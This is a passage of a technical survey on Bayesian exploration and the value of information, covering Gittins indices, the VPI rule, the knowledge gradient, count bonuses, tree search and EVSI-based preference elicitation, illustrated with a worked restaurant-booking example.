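A simpler agent could treat its current estimates as true, choose the best policy for them, update them on what happens, and repeat. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace this shortcut to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who warned that it might never discover a good policy that looked bad at first. In the example, this agent would book the familiar restaurant every evening. Even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly, its estimate for the new restaurant would stay at 50% because it would never get any evidence about that restaurant.

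The Bayes-optimal policy does not always explore, so a learner that follows it may never find the best policy for its actual environment. In an example by Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed and can eat there for a reward of 21 each time. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of offering better food and is otherwise empty, and going there incurs a penalty of 5. The best policy is to check the bush if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and to stay on the weed if it is low. If the caterpillar stays, it never finds out whether the bush had better food.

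### The restaurant over T evenings

The repeated dinner problem from earlier is simple enough to solve for any number of evenings T. The probability of "quiet" is 0.6 until the assistant books the quiet or the lively place, and 0 or 1 after that.

Let W(T) be the best expected total when T evenings remain and the assistant still has its original belief. Once it knows the person's taste, it earns 10 every evening. The Bellman equation is therefore

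W(T) = max of 6 + 10(T − 1), 4 + 10(T − 1) and 7 + W(T − 1),

where the terms stand for booking the quiet, lively or mixed place tonight. Starting from W(0) = 0, this gives W(1) = 7, W(2) = 16 and W(3) = 26. For every T of 2 or more, W(T) = 10T − 4.

| Evenings | Clairvoyant value | Always mixed | Quiet place first | Minimum Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
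| 3 | 30 | 21 | 26 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 96 | 4 |

Always booking the mixed place loses 3T over T evenings, while trying the quiet place first loses 4 for any T. The mixed place is best for a single evening, because the assistant has no later booking to improve. From T = 2, trying the quiet place first is better, and the regret stays at 4 because one meal removes the uncertainty. When evidence is noisy, the regret can keep growing for longer, and later theorems bound how fast it grows.

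A better compromise reduces the loss from ignorance, but learning then takes more dinners to be worthwhile. If the mixed place were worth 9, always booking it would lose only T in total. Trying the quiet place first would still lose 4, so it would be better only if T were at least 5.

Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the dinners never end and each counts γ times as much as the one before. Trying the quiet place first is worth 6 + 10γ/(1 − γ), and always booking the mixed place is worth 7/(1 − γ), so trying the quiet place is better if γ is above 1/4. If the mixed place were worth 9 per dinner instead of 7, γ would have to be above 3/4, and a less patient assistant would never learn the person's taste.

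### Why exact solutions stop at small problems

The restaurant assistant can only ever hold three beliefs, but most problems allow far more. Duff and Barto describe an MDP with two states, two actions and unknown transition probabilities. The agent needs four Beta distributions, so each hyper-state contains eight counts as well as the physical state. They report that Bellman called the growth in the number of hyper-states the "problem of the expanding grid".

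The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, but many histories lead to the same counts, and a planner can treat those as one. In Jacko's version of the two-armed bandit, the state is the number of successes and failures for each treatment. With 100 patients, there are 4^100 (about 10^60) possible sequences of treatments and results, but only about 4.6 million sets of counts. A computer can work backwards through all these counts, starting from the last patient. Jacko argues that researchers can solve much larger bandit problems exactly than they commonly believe.

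Merging histories helps less when there are more counts. An MDP with five states and two actions has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 counts if any state can follow any other. There are nearly 10^40 ways to divide 100 steps among them. Some of these match no possible path, but far too many remain to list. Researchers therefore use approximations, some of which estimate the value of the information from a single action.

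### The Gittins index

Bandit problems with many arms would also be too large to solve if the planner had to consider every combination of beliefs. Ten arms with 100 possible beliefs each have 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. John Gittins showed that the planner can instead give each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and always play the arm with the highest one. Each index depends only on its own arm, so the planner can solve a separate, small problem for each arm. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues state Gittins's theorem from his 1979 paper.

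To find an arm's index, imagine that the agent plays only this arm and may stop whenever it likes, depending on the results so far. The index is

G = max over stopping rules of E[discounted reward before stopping] / E[discounted number of plays before stopping].

The new restaurant from before has counts of 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going once and stopping gives a ratio of 0.5. Another rule is to keep going back until the first bad evening. The chance that the first t evenings are all good is 1/(t + 1), so this rule gives an expected discounted reward of about 1.73 over about 2.56 discounted visits. The index is therefore at least the ratio of these, about 0.68. If the dinners continue indefinitely, the assistant should try the new restaurant before settling for one that the person enjoys on 65% of evenings. The index is higher than the estimate of 0.5 because the assistant can use what it learns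 to decide when to stop going.

Duff and Barto set out the conditions the theorem requires. The arms must be statistically independent, and the agent must play one at a time while the others stay unchanged and yield no reward. The agent must aim to maximise discounted reward over an unlimited future. Most MDPs don't meet these conditions, because an action can move the agent to a state with different options. Duff and Barto suggested an approximation in which each action available in the current state counts as an arm, and playing it lasts until the agent returns to that state. They did not yet have experimental results for it.

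The quiet and lively places break the independence condition, because a bad evening at one shows that the other would be good. A fourth place might offer a tasting menu that is always worth 6.5, where the person's comments on the dishes reveal which kind of evening they prefer. Booking it first loses 3.5, and the assistant makes no mistakes after that, so it beats the quiet place's expected loss of 4. But the tasting menu's own reward never varies, so its index is 6.5, which is below the mixed place's 7, and a planner that followed the indices would never book it. An agent that is unsure what someone wants often has options whose main benefit is what they reveal about other options.

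### Separating the value of information from the rest

V\* combines the reward an agent can expect from its present position with the benefit of what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues separate the two. If h is the history so far and h₀ the history at the start, they write

V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀).

They call the term in brackets the value of information and the last term the value of opportunity, which is what the present state would be worth to an agent with its original beliefs. The equation is true by definition.

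Suppose ten dinners are planned and the assistant has booked the quiet place for the first. The other nine are worth 90 to it, because it now knows the person's taste. With its original belief they would be worth W(9) = 86, so the value of information is 4. This is much less than the EVPI of 27 for nine dinners, because an agent without the information would run the same experiment one evening later. When a history reveals the whole truth, the value of information, averaged over the possible truths, is the minimum Bayesian regret of the remaining problem.

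For a particular history, this value can be negative. If the caterpillar finds the bush empty and is left with the weed, it expects less reward than it did before looking, even if looking was the right decision. The EVSI avoids this by averaging over everything the agent might have found.

Lidayan and colleagues use the decomposition to explain why exploration bonuses sometimes fail. If an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, it may keep watching a television that changes channels at random. Its history grows, but the new observations don't help it earn more reward, so the value of information is zero. They prove that a bonus cannot change which learning policy is best if it has the form γf(h′) − f(h), where h is the history, h′ is the history one step later, and f is a function of the history. When f is bounded, the discounted bonuses along any path cancel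 except for −f(h₀), which is the same for every policy.

They also give a formula that breaks down a learner's lost value by step. They use "Bayesian regret" for the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal learner, whereas the usual comparison is with the clairvoyant agent. This shortfall is the expected sum, over all steps, of V\* minus the value of taking the chosen action and then acting optimally. The assistant that books the mixed place for all ten dinners loses 3 on each of the first eight evenings by putting off the experiment, 2 on the ninth, and nothing on the tenth, when the mixed place is the right choice. The total is 26, the difference between 96 and 70.

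This is also the value of information as Wei defines it, the gain from closed-loop planning, which anticipates future observations, over open-loop planning, which does not. Both planners update their beliefs as they act. Suppose that a meal at the mixed place also revealed the person's taste. The open-loop planner would book it to get the 7, learn the taste by accident and earn 97 over ten dinners. The closed-loop planner could do no better, so Wei's value of information would be zero, even though learning would raise the total from 70 to 97.

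Wei also relates the benefit of anticipation to information gain, which measures how far an observation is expected to move the agent's beliefs. Consider how much more an open-loop plan is worth on average if the agent makes it after the next observation instead of before. Wei proves that this gain is at most

R_max/(1 − γ) × √(2 × information gain),

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. An observation that cannot change the agent's beliefs is therefore worth nothing, though the reverse does not follow. The bound can also be very loose. Learning the restaurant-goer's taste is an information gain of 0.67 in natural units, so the bound is 11.6/(1 − γ). The actual gain is 3/(1 − γ), and even a perfect dinner every evening would be worth only 10/(1 − γ).

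Wei's main result concerns active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience in which agents value information gain as well as reward. Wei adds the expected information gain to an open-loop planner's reward as a bonus. This lowers the upper bound on the planner's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy, but it does not prove that the agent earns more. The proof also needs strong assumptions, including that the planner with the bonus starts out no further from the Bayes-optimal policy, by a certain measure, than the planner without it, and that every step brings an information gain of at least 2. With two possible tastes, the total gain over all the dinners cannot exceed 0.69. More generally, an agent learning which of a finite list of fixed reward functions is the true one has only a limited amount to learn, so it cannot keep gaining 2 at every step.

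## Estimating what an exploratory action is worth (from 1998)

An agent that cannot solve the Bellman equation over its beliefs still has to decide when to try an action that looks second-best. It can estimate how much trying it would improve later choices and compare that gain with the reward it gives up now. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) builds an algorithm on this idea, using Howard's value of information.

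### The rule

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a single estimate of each Q-value and adjusts it after every step, whereas Dearden and colleagues keep a probability distribution over each Q-value. They then work out what the agent would gain by learning one action's Q-value exactly.

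Let μ(a) be the mean of the distribution for action a, let a₁ be the action with the highest mean, and let a₂ be the runner-up. Learning that an action is really worth x helps only if it changes the agent's choice, which can happen in two ways:

- The best action proves worse than the second best. If a₁ is worth x and x is below μ(a₂), the agent switches to a₂ and gains μ(a₂) − x.
- Another action proves better than the best. If some other action is worth x and x is above μ(a₁), the agent switches to it and gains x − μ(a₁).

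Otherwise the gain is zero. The value of perfect information about an action, VPI(a), is the gain averaged over the distribution of its Q-value. Trying a instead of a₁ lowers the expected return by μ(a₁) − μ(a), so the agent should choose the action for which VPI(a) exceeds this loss by the most, which is the action with the highest μ(a) + VPI(a).

For one visit in the restaurant example, the scores are:

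| | Mean | VPI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet place | 6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Lively place | 4 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Mixed place | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The assistant tries the quiet place. If that place proves to be worth 10, each later booking there will earn 3 more than a booking at the mixed place. The mixed place has a value of perfect information (VPI) of zero because the assistant already knows its value. If the mixed place were instead worth either 10 or 4 with even odds, the assistant would switch to the quiet place on learning that the value was 4. The quiet place has an expected value of 6, so switching would gain 6 − 4 = 2. This would happen half the time, so the VPI would be 1.

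Dearden and colleagues also tested a form of posterior sampling, which draws one value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. They object that its choices depend only on how likely each action is to be the best, and not on how much better it might be. If the quiet place were worth only 7.1 on a quiet evening, posterior sampling would still book it 60% of the time, for a possible gain of 0.1. The quiet place's VPI would fall to 0.06, and the VPI rule would book the mixed place.

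### Where the distributions come from

The 1998 algorithm assumes that the total reward after each action has a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. When the agent updates its beliefs, it cannot observe that total, only one reward and the next state, whose own value is uncertain. A simple update that ignored part of this uncertainty made the agent confident too soon. A "mixture" update, which averages over the possible values of the next state, took more computation but gave the best results overall.

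*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first published in 1999) gets the distributions from a model of the environment. The agent draws MDPs from its posterior, solves each as if it were the true one, and records the Q-value of every action. In the restaurant example, about six draws in ten would give the quiet place a reward of 10 and the rest would give it 0. The mean and the VPI are then averages over the draws.

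Solving new MDPs at every step takes a lot of computation. One of the paper's shortcuts keeps the sampled MDPs and reweights them as evidence comes in. Another keeps them but resamples the part of each MDP that the latest step provided information about, then updates the affected Q-values.

### Results on small problems

The 1998 paper used three test problems, each with a tempting but inferior strategy. In the chain, one action leads through a row of states to a reward of 10, while the other gives a reward of 2 at once and returns the agent to the start. 20% of the time, the agent's chosen action is replaced by the other one. In the loop problem, two circular routes of equal length give rewards of 1 and 2 per lap. In the maze, the agent should collect three flags before it reaches the goal.

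The table shows the total reward in each half of a run, averaged over ten runs. Each half lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and the loops, and 20,000 in the maze.

| Method | Chain | Loops | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI rule, mixture update | 1,697 / 2,417 | 326 / 340 | 818 / 1,100 |
| Posterior sampling of Q-values, mixture update | 1,210 / 1,307 | 204 / 237 | 128 / 122 |
| IEQL+, which adds a bonus for uncertainty | 2,344 / 2,557 | 264 / 293 | 269 / 253 |
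| Random choice weighted towards high estimates | 1,606 / 1,623 | 186 / 200 | 195 / 1,024 |

IEQL+ beat the VPI rule on the chain, although the paper's introduction describes the VPI rule as uniformly the best approach. In the maze, the VPI rule had a large advantage at first, but weighted random choice had nearly caught up by the second half. In the loops, the better route yields a reward of 400 per thousand steps and the other yields 200. The VPI rule averaged 340 with a standard deviation of 91.7, which is exactly what ten runs would produce if seven took the better route and three took the other.

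Those three runs illustrate a risk that Dearden and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the rule can permanently stop trying an action. Because of this, they could not prove that the rule eventually finds the best policy. Adding some random choices would guarantee that it does.

The 1999 experiments compared the VPI methods with prioritized sweeping, which keeps a single estimated model and concentrates its computation on the states whose values are most likely to change. The test mazes had 18 and 56 states, and each included a trap square with a reward of −10. In the small maze, the VPI methods stopped exploring the trap after a few visits, so they did better than prioritized sweeping unless they used very few draws. In the larger maze, they did better early in learning. Solving fresh draws worked best but needed about ten times as much computation as repairing old ones. Reweighting old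 draws failed to settle on a policy in some trials.

### What the scores leave out

The rule gave the right first booking in the restaurant example, but partly by luck. Finding that the quiet place is bad also reveals that the lively place is good. The formula gives that outcome a gain of zero, as if the assistant would go back to the mixed place, but the assistant would book the lively place and gain 3. The true gain per later visit is therefore 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3, not 1.8.

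Both papers describe the VPI as an upper bound on what one exploratory step is worth, and the surveys by Amin and colleagues and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeat this. The example shows that the bound can fail when the values of different actions are linked. The 1998 algorithm assumes that these values are independent, though the paper acknowledges that most MDPs probably violate this assumption. The 1999 version samples whole MDPs, so its samples include the links, but the gain formula still compares one action's sampled value with the average values of the other actions.

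The same problem is clearer with the tasting menu from the previous section. The menu is always worth 6.5, so its VPI is zero and an agent following the rule never books it, even though it would reveal the person's taste with a smaller loss of reward than the quiet place.

The score also ignores the number of later visits, counting the gain from just one better booking however many the assistant will make. Suppose the dinners never end and each counts γ times as much as the one before. Once the truth is known, every later evening is worth 10, whichever taste the person has and whatever the assistant books tonight. This adds the same amount, 10γ/(1 − γ), to every Q-value, so the rule ranks the three places in the same order for every γ. It tries the quiet place even when γ is below 1/4, where always booking the mixed place would be better. If the mixed place were worth 9, the quiet place would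 score 6.6 and the rule would never explore, even with γ close to 1.

The VPI can also be too high, because one visit rarely reveals an action's exact value. Suppose a person is choosing between the new restaurant from before, with counts of 1 and 1, and a familiar one that they enjoy on 55% of evenings. Knowing the new restaurant's true success rate would be worth 0.45²/2, or about 0.101, to the next booking, but the information from one visit is worth only 0.058. Dearden and colleagues suggested shrinking the VPI by a constant to correct for this, but left it for later work.

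### Looking one step ahead

The knowledge gradient, which Warren Powell, Peter Frazier, Ilya Ryzhov and others developed, avoids several of these errors. It values what the agent will actually see after trying an action:

KG(a) = E[highest mean after trying a] − highest mean now.

The knowledge gradient, KG(a), is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) from trying action a once. An agent that earns rewards while it learns chooses the action with the highest μ(a) + N × KG(a), where N is the number of choices left after the current one. In the restaurant example, KG is 3 for the quiet place, the lively place and the tasting menu, and 0 for the mixed place. If at least one more dinner will follow, the assistant makes the optimal choice by booking the tasting menu if it is available and the quiet place otherwise. On the last evening it books the mixed place, which is also optimal.

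The method is also common in Bayesian optimization, where researchers choose which expensive experiment to run next. Powell writes on his web page *The Knowledge Gradient* that people in that field call it an "acquisition function", but he prefers "policy" because he sees these problems as a special case of sequential decisions.

Its weakness is that the best choice may change only after several observations. Suppose two friends can each independently tell the person's mood with 60% accuracy. If one friend answers "quiet", the probability of "quiet" rises from 0.6 to 0.69, and an answer of "lively" lowers it to 0.5. The mixed place is best in both cases, so one friend's answer is worth nothing. But there is a 0.28 chance that both friends answer "quiet", which raises the probability of "quiet" to 0.77 and makes the quiet place worth 7.71, or 0.71 more than the mixed place. Together, the two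 answers are worth 0.28 × 0.71, or about 0.2.

If each answer reduced the total reward by 0.05, an assistant that looked one step ahead would never ask. It would do better to ask the first friend, and to ask the second only after hearing "quiet". The average deduction would be 0.076, leaving a net gain of about 0.12. In an extreme case, such as a coded message and its key, either one alone may leave the assistant's belief at 0.6, while the two together could be worth the full EVPI of 3.

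The VPI rule sometimes avoids this problem because VPI measures the value of learning an action's true expected reward. Suppose the new restaurant has counts of 10 and 10, and the person enjoys the familiar one on 52.5% of evenings. One more good evening would raise the new restaurant's estimate only from 50% to 52.4%, so its knowledge gradient is zero however many evenings remain. Its VPI is about 0.033, which brings its score to 0.533. This exceeds the familiar restaurant's 0.525, so the VPI rule selects the new restaurant, which is the better choice if enough evenings remain.

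Some planners look less far ahead than either method. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) points out that several algorithms published between 2003 and 2019, which learn values without a model, plan as if their current beliefs would never change. The paper calls this "myopic", a term also used for the 1998 rule, but that rule allows for one change of belief.

### A bonus for unfamiliar actions

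An agent can also skip the calculation and add a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved how close such an agent comes to the Bayes-optimal policy. Their agent plans with its average transition probabilities and adds

β / (1 + n(s, a))

to the reward for taking action a in state s. Here n(s, a) is the number of times it has done so, including the imaginary observations in its prior, and β is a constant. The agent leaves its beliefs unchanged while it plans, so an ordinary MDP method can find the plan.

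Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent looks H steps ahead. With β = 2H², and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected reward over the next H steps is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but about

(|S||A|H⁶ / ε²) × log(|S||A| / δ)

steps, up to a constant factor, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof depends on the bonus being large enough to cover everything the agent could gain by updating its beliefs. One more observation changes the estimated probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so this possible gain shrinks as n grows, and a bonus that shrinks at the same rate can still cover it.

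The guarantee is loose. For a chain with five states, two actions and H = 6, it allows about 47 million suboptimal steps at ε = 0.1, before including the logarithmic and constant factors. When Kolter and Ng tested the method on such a chain for 5,000 steps, it did best with β = 2.5, while the theorem requires 72. With both methods at their best settings, it collected more reward than a similar method that explores more because its bonus shrinks only as 1/√n.

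Kolter and Ng also proved that a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can leave an agent with an inferior policy forever. Their example has one slot machine that pays 1 with probability 3/4 and another that always pays slightly less than 3/4. With probability above 0.15, early bad luck makes the first machine look worse than the second by more than the bonus. The agent then switches to the second machine and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the Bayes-optimal policy can fail in the same way, as in the caterpillar example.

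A bonus based on counts does not reflect what the agent could do with the knowledge. It would favour visiting an untried restaurant even if the assistant were certain that the restaurant was worth between 0 and 3. The VPI of a visit would then be zero, because the mixed place would be better in any case.

### Searching the tree of beliefs

A planner with more computing time can look several steps ahead. It builds a tree of the actions available now, the possible results of each, the beliefs that would follow, the actions available then, and so on. A search two steps deep would find the value of asking both friends. But the tree quickly becomes too large to search in full.

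*Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) reduced the computation by sampling. The planner uses its posterior to choose which actions to explore in the tree, and examines only some of their possible results. The paper reports that searching deeper led to better choices than the VPI rule.

Guez, Silver and Dayan went further in 2012 with Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, or BAMCP. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe how it works. For each simulated future, the planner draws one MDP from its posterior and keeps it until the simulation ends. Where the simulation follows a history h that is already in the tree, it picks the action with the highest

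Q(s, h, a) + c √(log n(s, h) / n(s, h, a)),

where Q is the average return so far, the n's count earlier simulations, and c sets how much to explore. Beyond the known part of the tree, a simpler policy finishes the simulation.

Sorting the simulations by what happened in them has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule, so the tree accounts for learning even though the planner never updates its beliefs during a simulation. Suppose the planner simulates 1,000 series of dinners, and about 600 of them assume that the person wants quiet. Every simulation in which the quiet place goes well comes from those 600. The average returns on that branch therefore describe only worlds that fit the evidence, and the best booking there is the quiet place again.

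With enough simulations, BAMCP's choices converge to those of the Bayes-optimal policy. According to the survey, it outperformed the VPI rule, Kolter and Ng's bonus and a form of posterior sampling on several simulated problems. But the agent has to run many simulations before each action.

### Cross-values

In *Knowledge Is Reward*, Ambrogioni (2021) tries to make exploration easier to learn by changing when the agent receives its reward. The method uses the cross-value v(e′; e), which is what an agent would earn in environment e by following the best policy for environment e′, so it reflects the reward lost by acting on a wrong belief. Ambrogioni defines the value of current information, vᶜ, as the average cross-value when e and e′ are drawn independently from the agent's beliefs. The value of future information is the Bayes-optimal value minus vᶜ.

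For one dinner, vᶜ is 5.2, the same as posterior sampling earns. Over ten dinners, vᶜ is 52, because the imagined agent keeps acting on its first draw whatever happens. The Bayes-optimal value is 96, which leaves 44 for future information. These names are misleading here, because always booking the mixed place earns 70 without learning anything, so 18 of the 44 does not come from information. Cross-values leave out the mixed place, as does posterior sampling.

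Ambrogioni replaces each reward r with

r + γvᶜ(next) − vᶜ(now),

where "now" and "next" stand for the agent's situation and beliefs before and after the step. This pays the agent for useful information as soon as it arrives. With ten dinners and no discounting, booking the quiet place first brings 10 + 90 − 52 = 48 if the evening goes well and 0 + 90 − 52 = 38 if it doesn't, or 44 on average. Booking the mixed place brings 7 + 46.8 − 52 = 1.8. Under the original rewards, the same two bookings bring 6 and 7 on the first evening, and the benefit of trying the quiet place shows up only later. The added terms have the form that Lidayan and colleagues proved cannot change which learning policy is best.

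Cross-values also give an upper bound on the minimum Bayesian regret without solving the planning problem over beliefs. The clairvoyant value minus vᶜ is at least the minimum Bayesian regret, because vᶜ never exceeds the Bayes-optimal value. In the restaurant example this bound is 100 − 52 = 48, while the true minimum is 4. Even the policy of always booking the mixed place gives a tighter bound of 30.

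In one of Ambrogioni's experiments, an agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 7, and a cue at the opposite end shows which arm has the reward. Ordinary Q-learning, even with beliefs included in the state, learned to stop short of the arms and earned nothing. With the changed rewards, the agent learned in most runs to check the cue first.

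In another experiment, the squares of a grid pay out with different unknown probabilities, and the central square holds a map that gives evidence about all the others. On a 7 × 7 grid, Ambrogioni's method earned 15.3 on average, compared with 10.4 for both ordinary learning and posterior sampling. On a 3 × 3 grid, it earned 10.8 and posterior sampling earned 10.4. The learning methods used different kinds of neural network, which may explain part of the gap. Posterior sampling also has a more basic limitation. It only takes actions that would be best if the agent already knew the truth, so, as Ambrogioni notes, the agent cannot learn to consult a map or ask a question.

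## Choosing which question to ask about preferences (from 2000)

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can also ask them. A question earns no reward and takes the person's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer might change what the assistant does. Preference elicitation is the study of how to find out what people want in order to make decisions for them. In 2000, researchers in this field began to choose questions by their expected value of sample information (EVSI), which their papers usually call the expected value of information (EVOI).

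For a query q with possible answers r,

EVSI(q) = Σ P(r | q) × (best expected value after answer r) − best expected value now,

where the sum runs over the answers. If the query costs c(q), measured in the same units as the reward, a simple rule is to ask the query with the largest EVSI(q) − c(q), and to stop asking when no query has a positive difference.

### A question answered correctly 80% of the time

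Suppose the restaurant assistant asks whether the person wants a quiet or a lively evening, and people answer this correctly 80% of the time. The assistant hears "quiet" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

| Answer | Probability | Chance that the answer is true | Best booking | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quiet" | 0.56 | 0.48/0.56 = 0.857 | Quiet place | 8.57 |
| "Lively" | 0.44 | 0.32/0.44 = 0.727 | Lively place | 7.27 |

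The average is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8.0. Without the question, the assistant would book the mixed place and earn 7, so the question is worth 1.0. It would be worth 3 if people always answered correctly, so a 20% error rate removes two thirds of its value. If people were right less than about 61% of the time, the assistant would book the mixed place after either answer, and the question would be worth nothing.

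The value of asking again depends on the first answer. If the person's errors are independent, a second question is worth 0.29 after "quiet" and 1.09 after "lively", because "lively" contradicts the prior and leaves the assistant less sure. If each question carried a penalty of 0.6, the assistant should ask once, book the quiet place if the answer is "quiet", and ask again if it is "lively". In practice, someone who misunderstood the question may misunderstand it again, which would make the second answer worth less.

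The question that reduces the assistant's uncertainty most can be worth nothing if its answer doesn't affect the booking. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin. Suppose the assistant also thinks the person is equally likely to prefer red or white wine, and people always answer that question correctly. Asking about wine removes a full bit of uncertainty, while asking about the evening removes 0.27 bits on average. But if all three restaurants serve both kinds of wine, the answer about wine cannot change the booking, so that question is worth 0. The question about the evening is worth 1.0.

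### Choosing a prenatal test

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr applied EVSI to a medical decision. Doctors had two tests for chromosomal abnormalities in a fetus, such as Down's syndrome. Both increased the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate test increased it more. The best choice depends on how a woman feels about each outcome, but the standard practice was to recommend testing to all women over 35, regardless of their preferences.

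The decision model had 108 outcomes, and each woman's preferences gave every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Interviewers commonly measure a utility with a standard gamble. The woman chooses between having the outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. If she prefers the certain outcome, her utility for it is above p. In an ordinary interview, the interviewer repeats this question with different values of p until her preference changes, then moves on to the next outcome. Doing this for all 108 outcomes would take far too long.

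For each question, Chajewska and colleagues' program instead chose the outcome and the value of p with the highest EVSI. Although p can be any number between 0 and 1, they proved that the best value is always one at which two courses of action tie, so the program only had to check a limited number of values. Its prior came from the utilities of 51 pregnant women interviewed in an earlier study.

The program stopped when the expected loss from its current recommendation, which is the EVPI under its current beliefs, fell below a threshold. It estimated this loss by drawing utility functions from the posterior and finding the best course of action for each.

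The program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average with a loose threshold, depending on the woman's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter one. It never asked more than 16. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 with the loose threshold and between 0.001 and 0.015 with the strict one. Some women's losses were much larger, up to 0.28 with the loose threshold and 0.087 with the strict one. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few.

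The test conditions favoured the program. Chajewska and colleagues fitted the prior to data from four fifths of the women and tested it on the rest, so the two groups were similar. The program also treated every answer as correct. Chajewska and colleagues expected fewer errors than in ordinary interviews, because people make most of their mistakes when the two choices seem about equally good. Over 20 questions, the program's values of p were on average 0.21 away from the value at which the choices would seem equally good.

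### Errors and sequences of questions

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, added errors and costs. When the program asks whether a utility is at least p, the person wrongly answers "yes" with one fixed probability and wrongly answers "no" with another. The program updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so an answer shifts them without ruling anything out, as in the restaurant calculation.

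Boutilier's main concern was that the program valued only one question at a time. He treated the whole conversation as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The program can ask a question or make a final decision, which ends the process. With belief b, the best value is the larger of

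- the expected value of the best final decision now, and
- the maximum over q of −c(q) + γ Σ P(r | q, b) V\*(b after r).

This is the Bellman equation over beliefs from earlier, with questions among the actions.

In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring, and the person likes two neighbouring ones. The program doesn't know which two, and all six pairs are equally likely. Outcomes the person likes are worth about 0.95 and the others about 0.05. For each pair, the program can choose a gamble that gives either outcome with equal probability. It can also choose a safe decision worth about 0.75. One yes-or-no question about a single outcome leaves at least two possible pairs. With two pairs left, the best gamble is worth 0.95 if it matches the right pair and 0.5 if it matches the neighbouring one, or 0.725 on average. The program would still choose the safe decision, so each question on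 its own has an EVSI of zero.

But two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair. If people answered without errors, the program would need 2.67 questions on average. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, its expected value would be about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, ignoring discounting. A program that looks only one question ahead never asks anything and gets 0.75.

Boutilier could solve such problems only approximately. For a problem with four outcomes, the main computation took more than three hours, but it was done in advance, and the program then chose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was so rough that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. A poor approximation can thus cancel the theoretical advantage of looking further ahead.

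### Recommendations that double as questions

A choice query offers the person several options and asks which they like best. Online shops do much the same when they recommend a few products. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that the best set of k options to recommend is also a best choice query with k options, provided the program makes its decision after this one question. Under that condition, showing products the person is likely to want does not conflict with showing products that reveal the most about their taste.

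In the restaurant example with reliable answers, each pair of places can be valued as a recommendation or as a query. Its value as a recommendation is what the person gets by going to whichever of the two they prefer. Its value as a query is what the assistant can earn by hearing that preference and then booking any of the three places.

| Pair | Value as a recommendation | Value as a query |
|---|---|---|
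| Quiet and lively | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet and mixed | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8 | 10 |
| Lively and mixed | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 | 10 |

All three pairs are equally good queries, because the person's choice always reveals their taste. The best pair to recommend, the quiet place and the lively place, is therefore also one of the best queries.

For reliable answers, the proof has two steps:

1. A set is worth at least as much as a query as it is as a recommendation, because the assistant can always book whatever the person picked.
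2. Take any query and replace each option with what the assistant would book if the person picked that option. The new set, as a recommendation, is worth at least as much as the original query. Whatever the assistant would have booked after the person's answer is in the new set, and the person will choose it or something they like at least as much.

The first step shows that the best recommendation set is worth at least as much when used as a query. The second step shows that no query is worth more than that set is as a recommendation, so no query is better than the set itself.

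The best pair leaves out the mixed place, even though it is the best single booking. A shop that lists the two options with the highest expected values would show the mixed and quiet places, which together are worth only 8.8. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, point out that such a list is best if people choose from it at random.

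The result also saves computation. To find the EVSI of a query directly, a program has to find the best decision after every possible answer. If each decision is a policy in an MDP, comparing 1,000 questions with two answers each means solving 2,000 planning problems. Finding a good recommendation set is easier because each added option helps less as the set grows. Adding the most helpful option at each step therefore gives a set worth at least 63% of the best one, if answers are reliable and no utility is negative. In the restaurant example, this method picks the mixed place and then the quiet place, which gives a value of 8.8 out of 10. Viappiani and Boutilier also use the replacement from the second step of the proof as a search method. A person who would pick the mixed place over the quiet one wants a lively evening, so the assistant replaces the mixed place with the lively one and reaches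 the best pair.

Their 2010 paper also gives worst-case guarantees for two models of human error. In one, the person picks each option other than their favourite with the same small probability. In the other, the logistic model, mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. The chance of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(u(x) − u(y)))),

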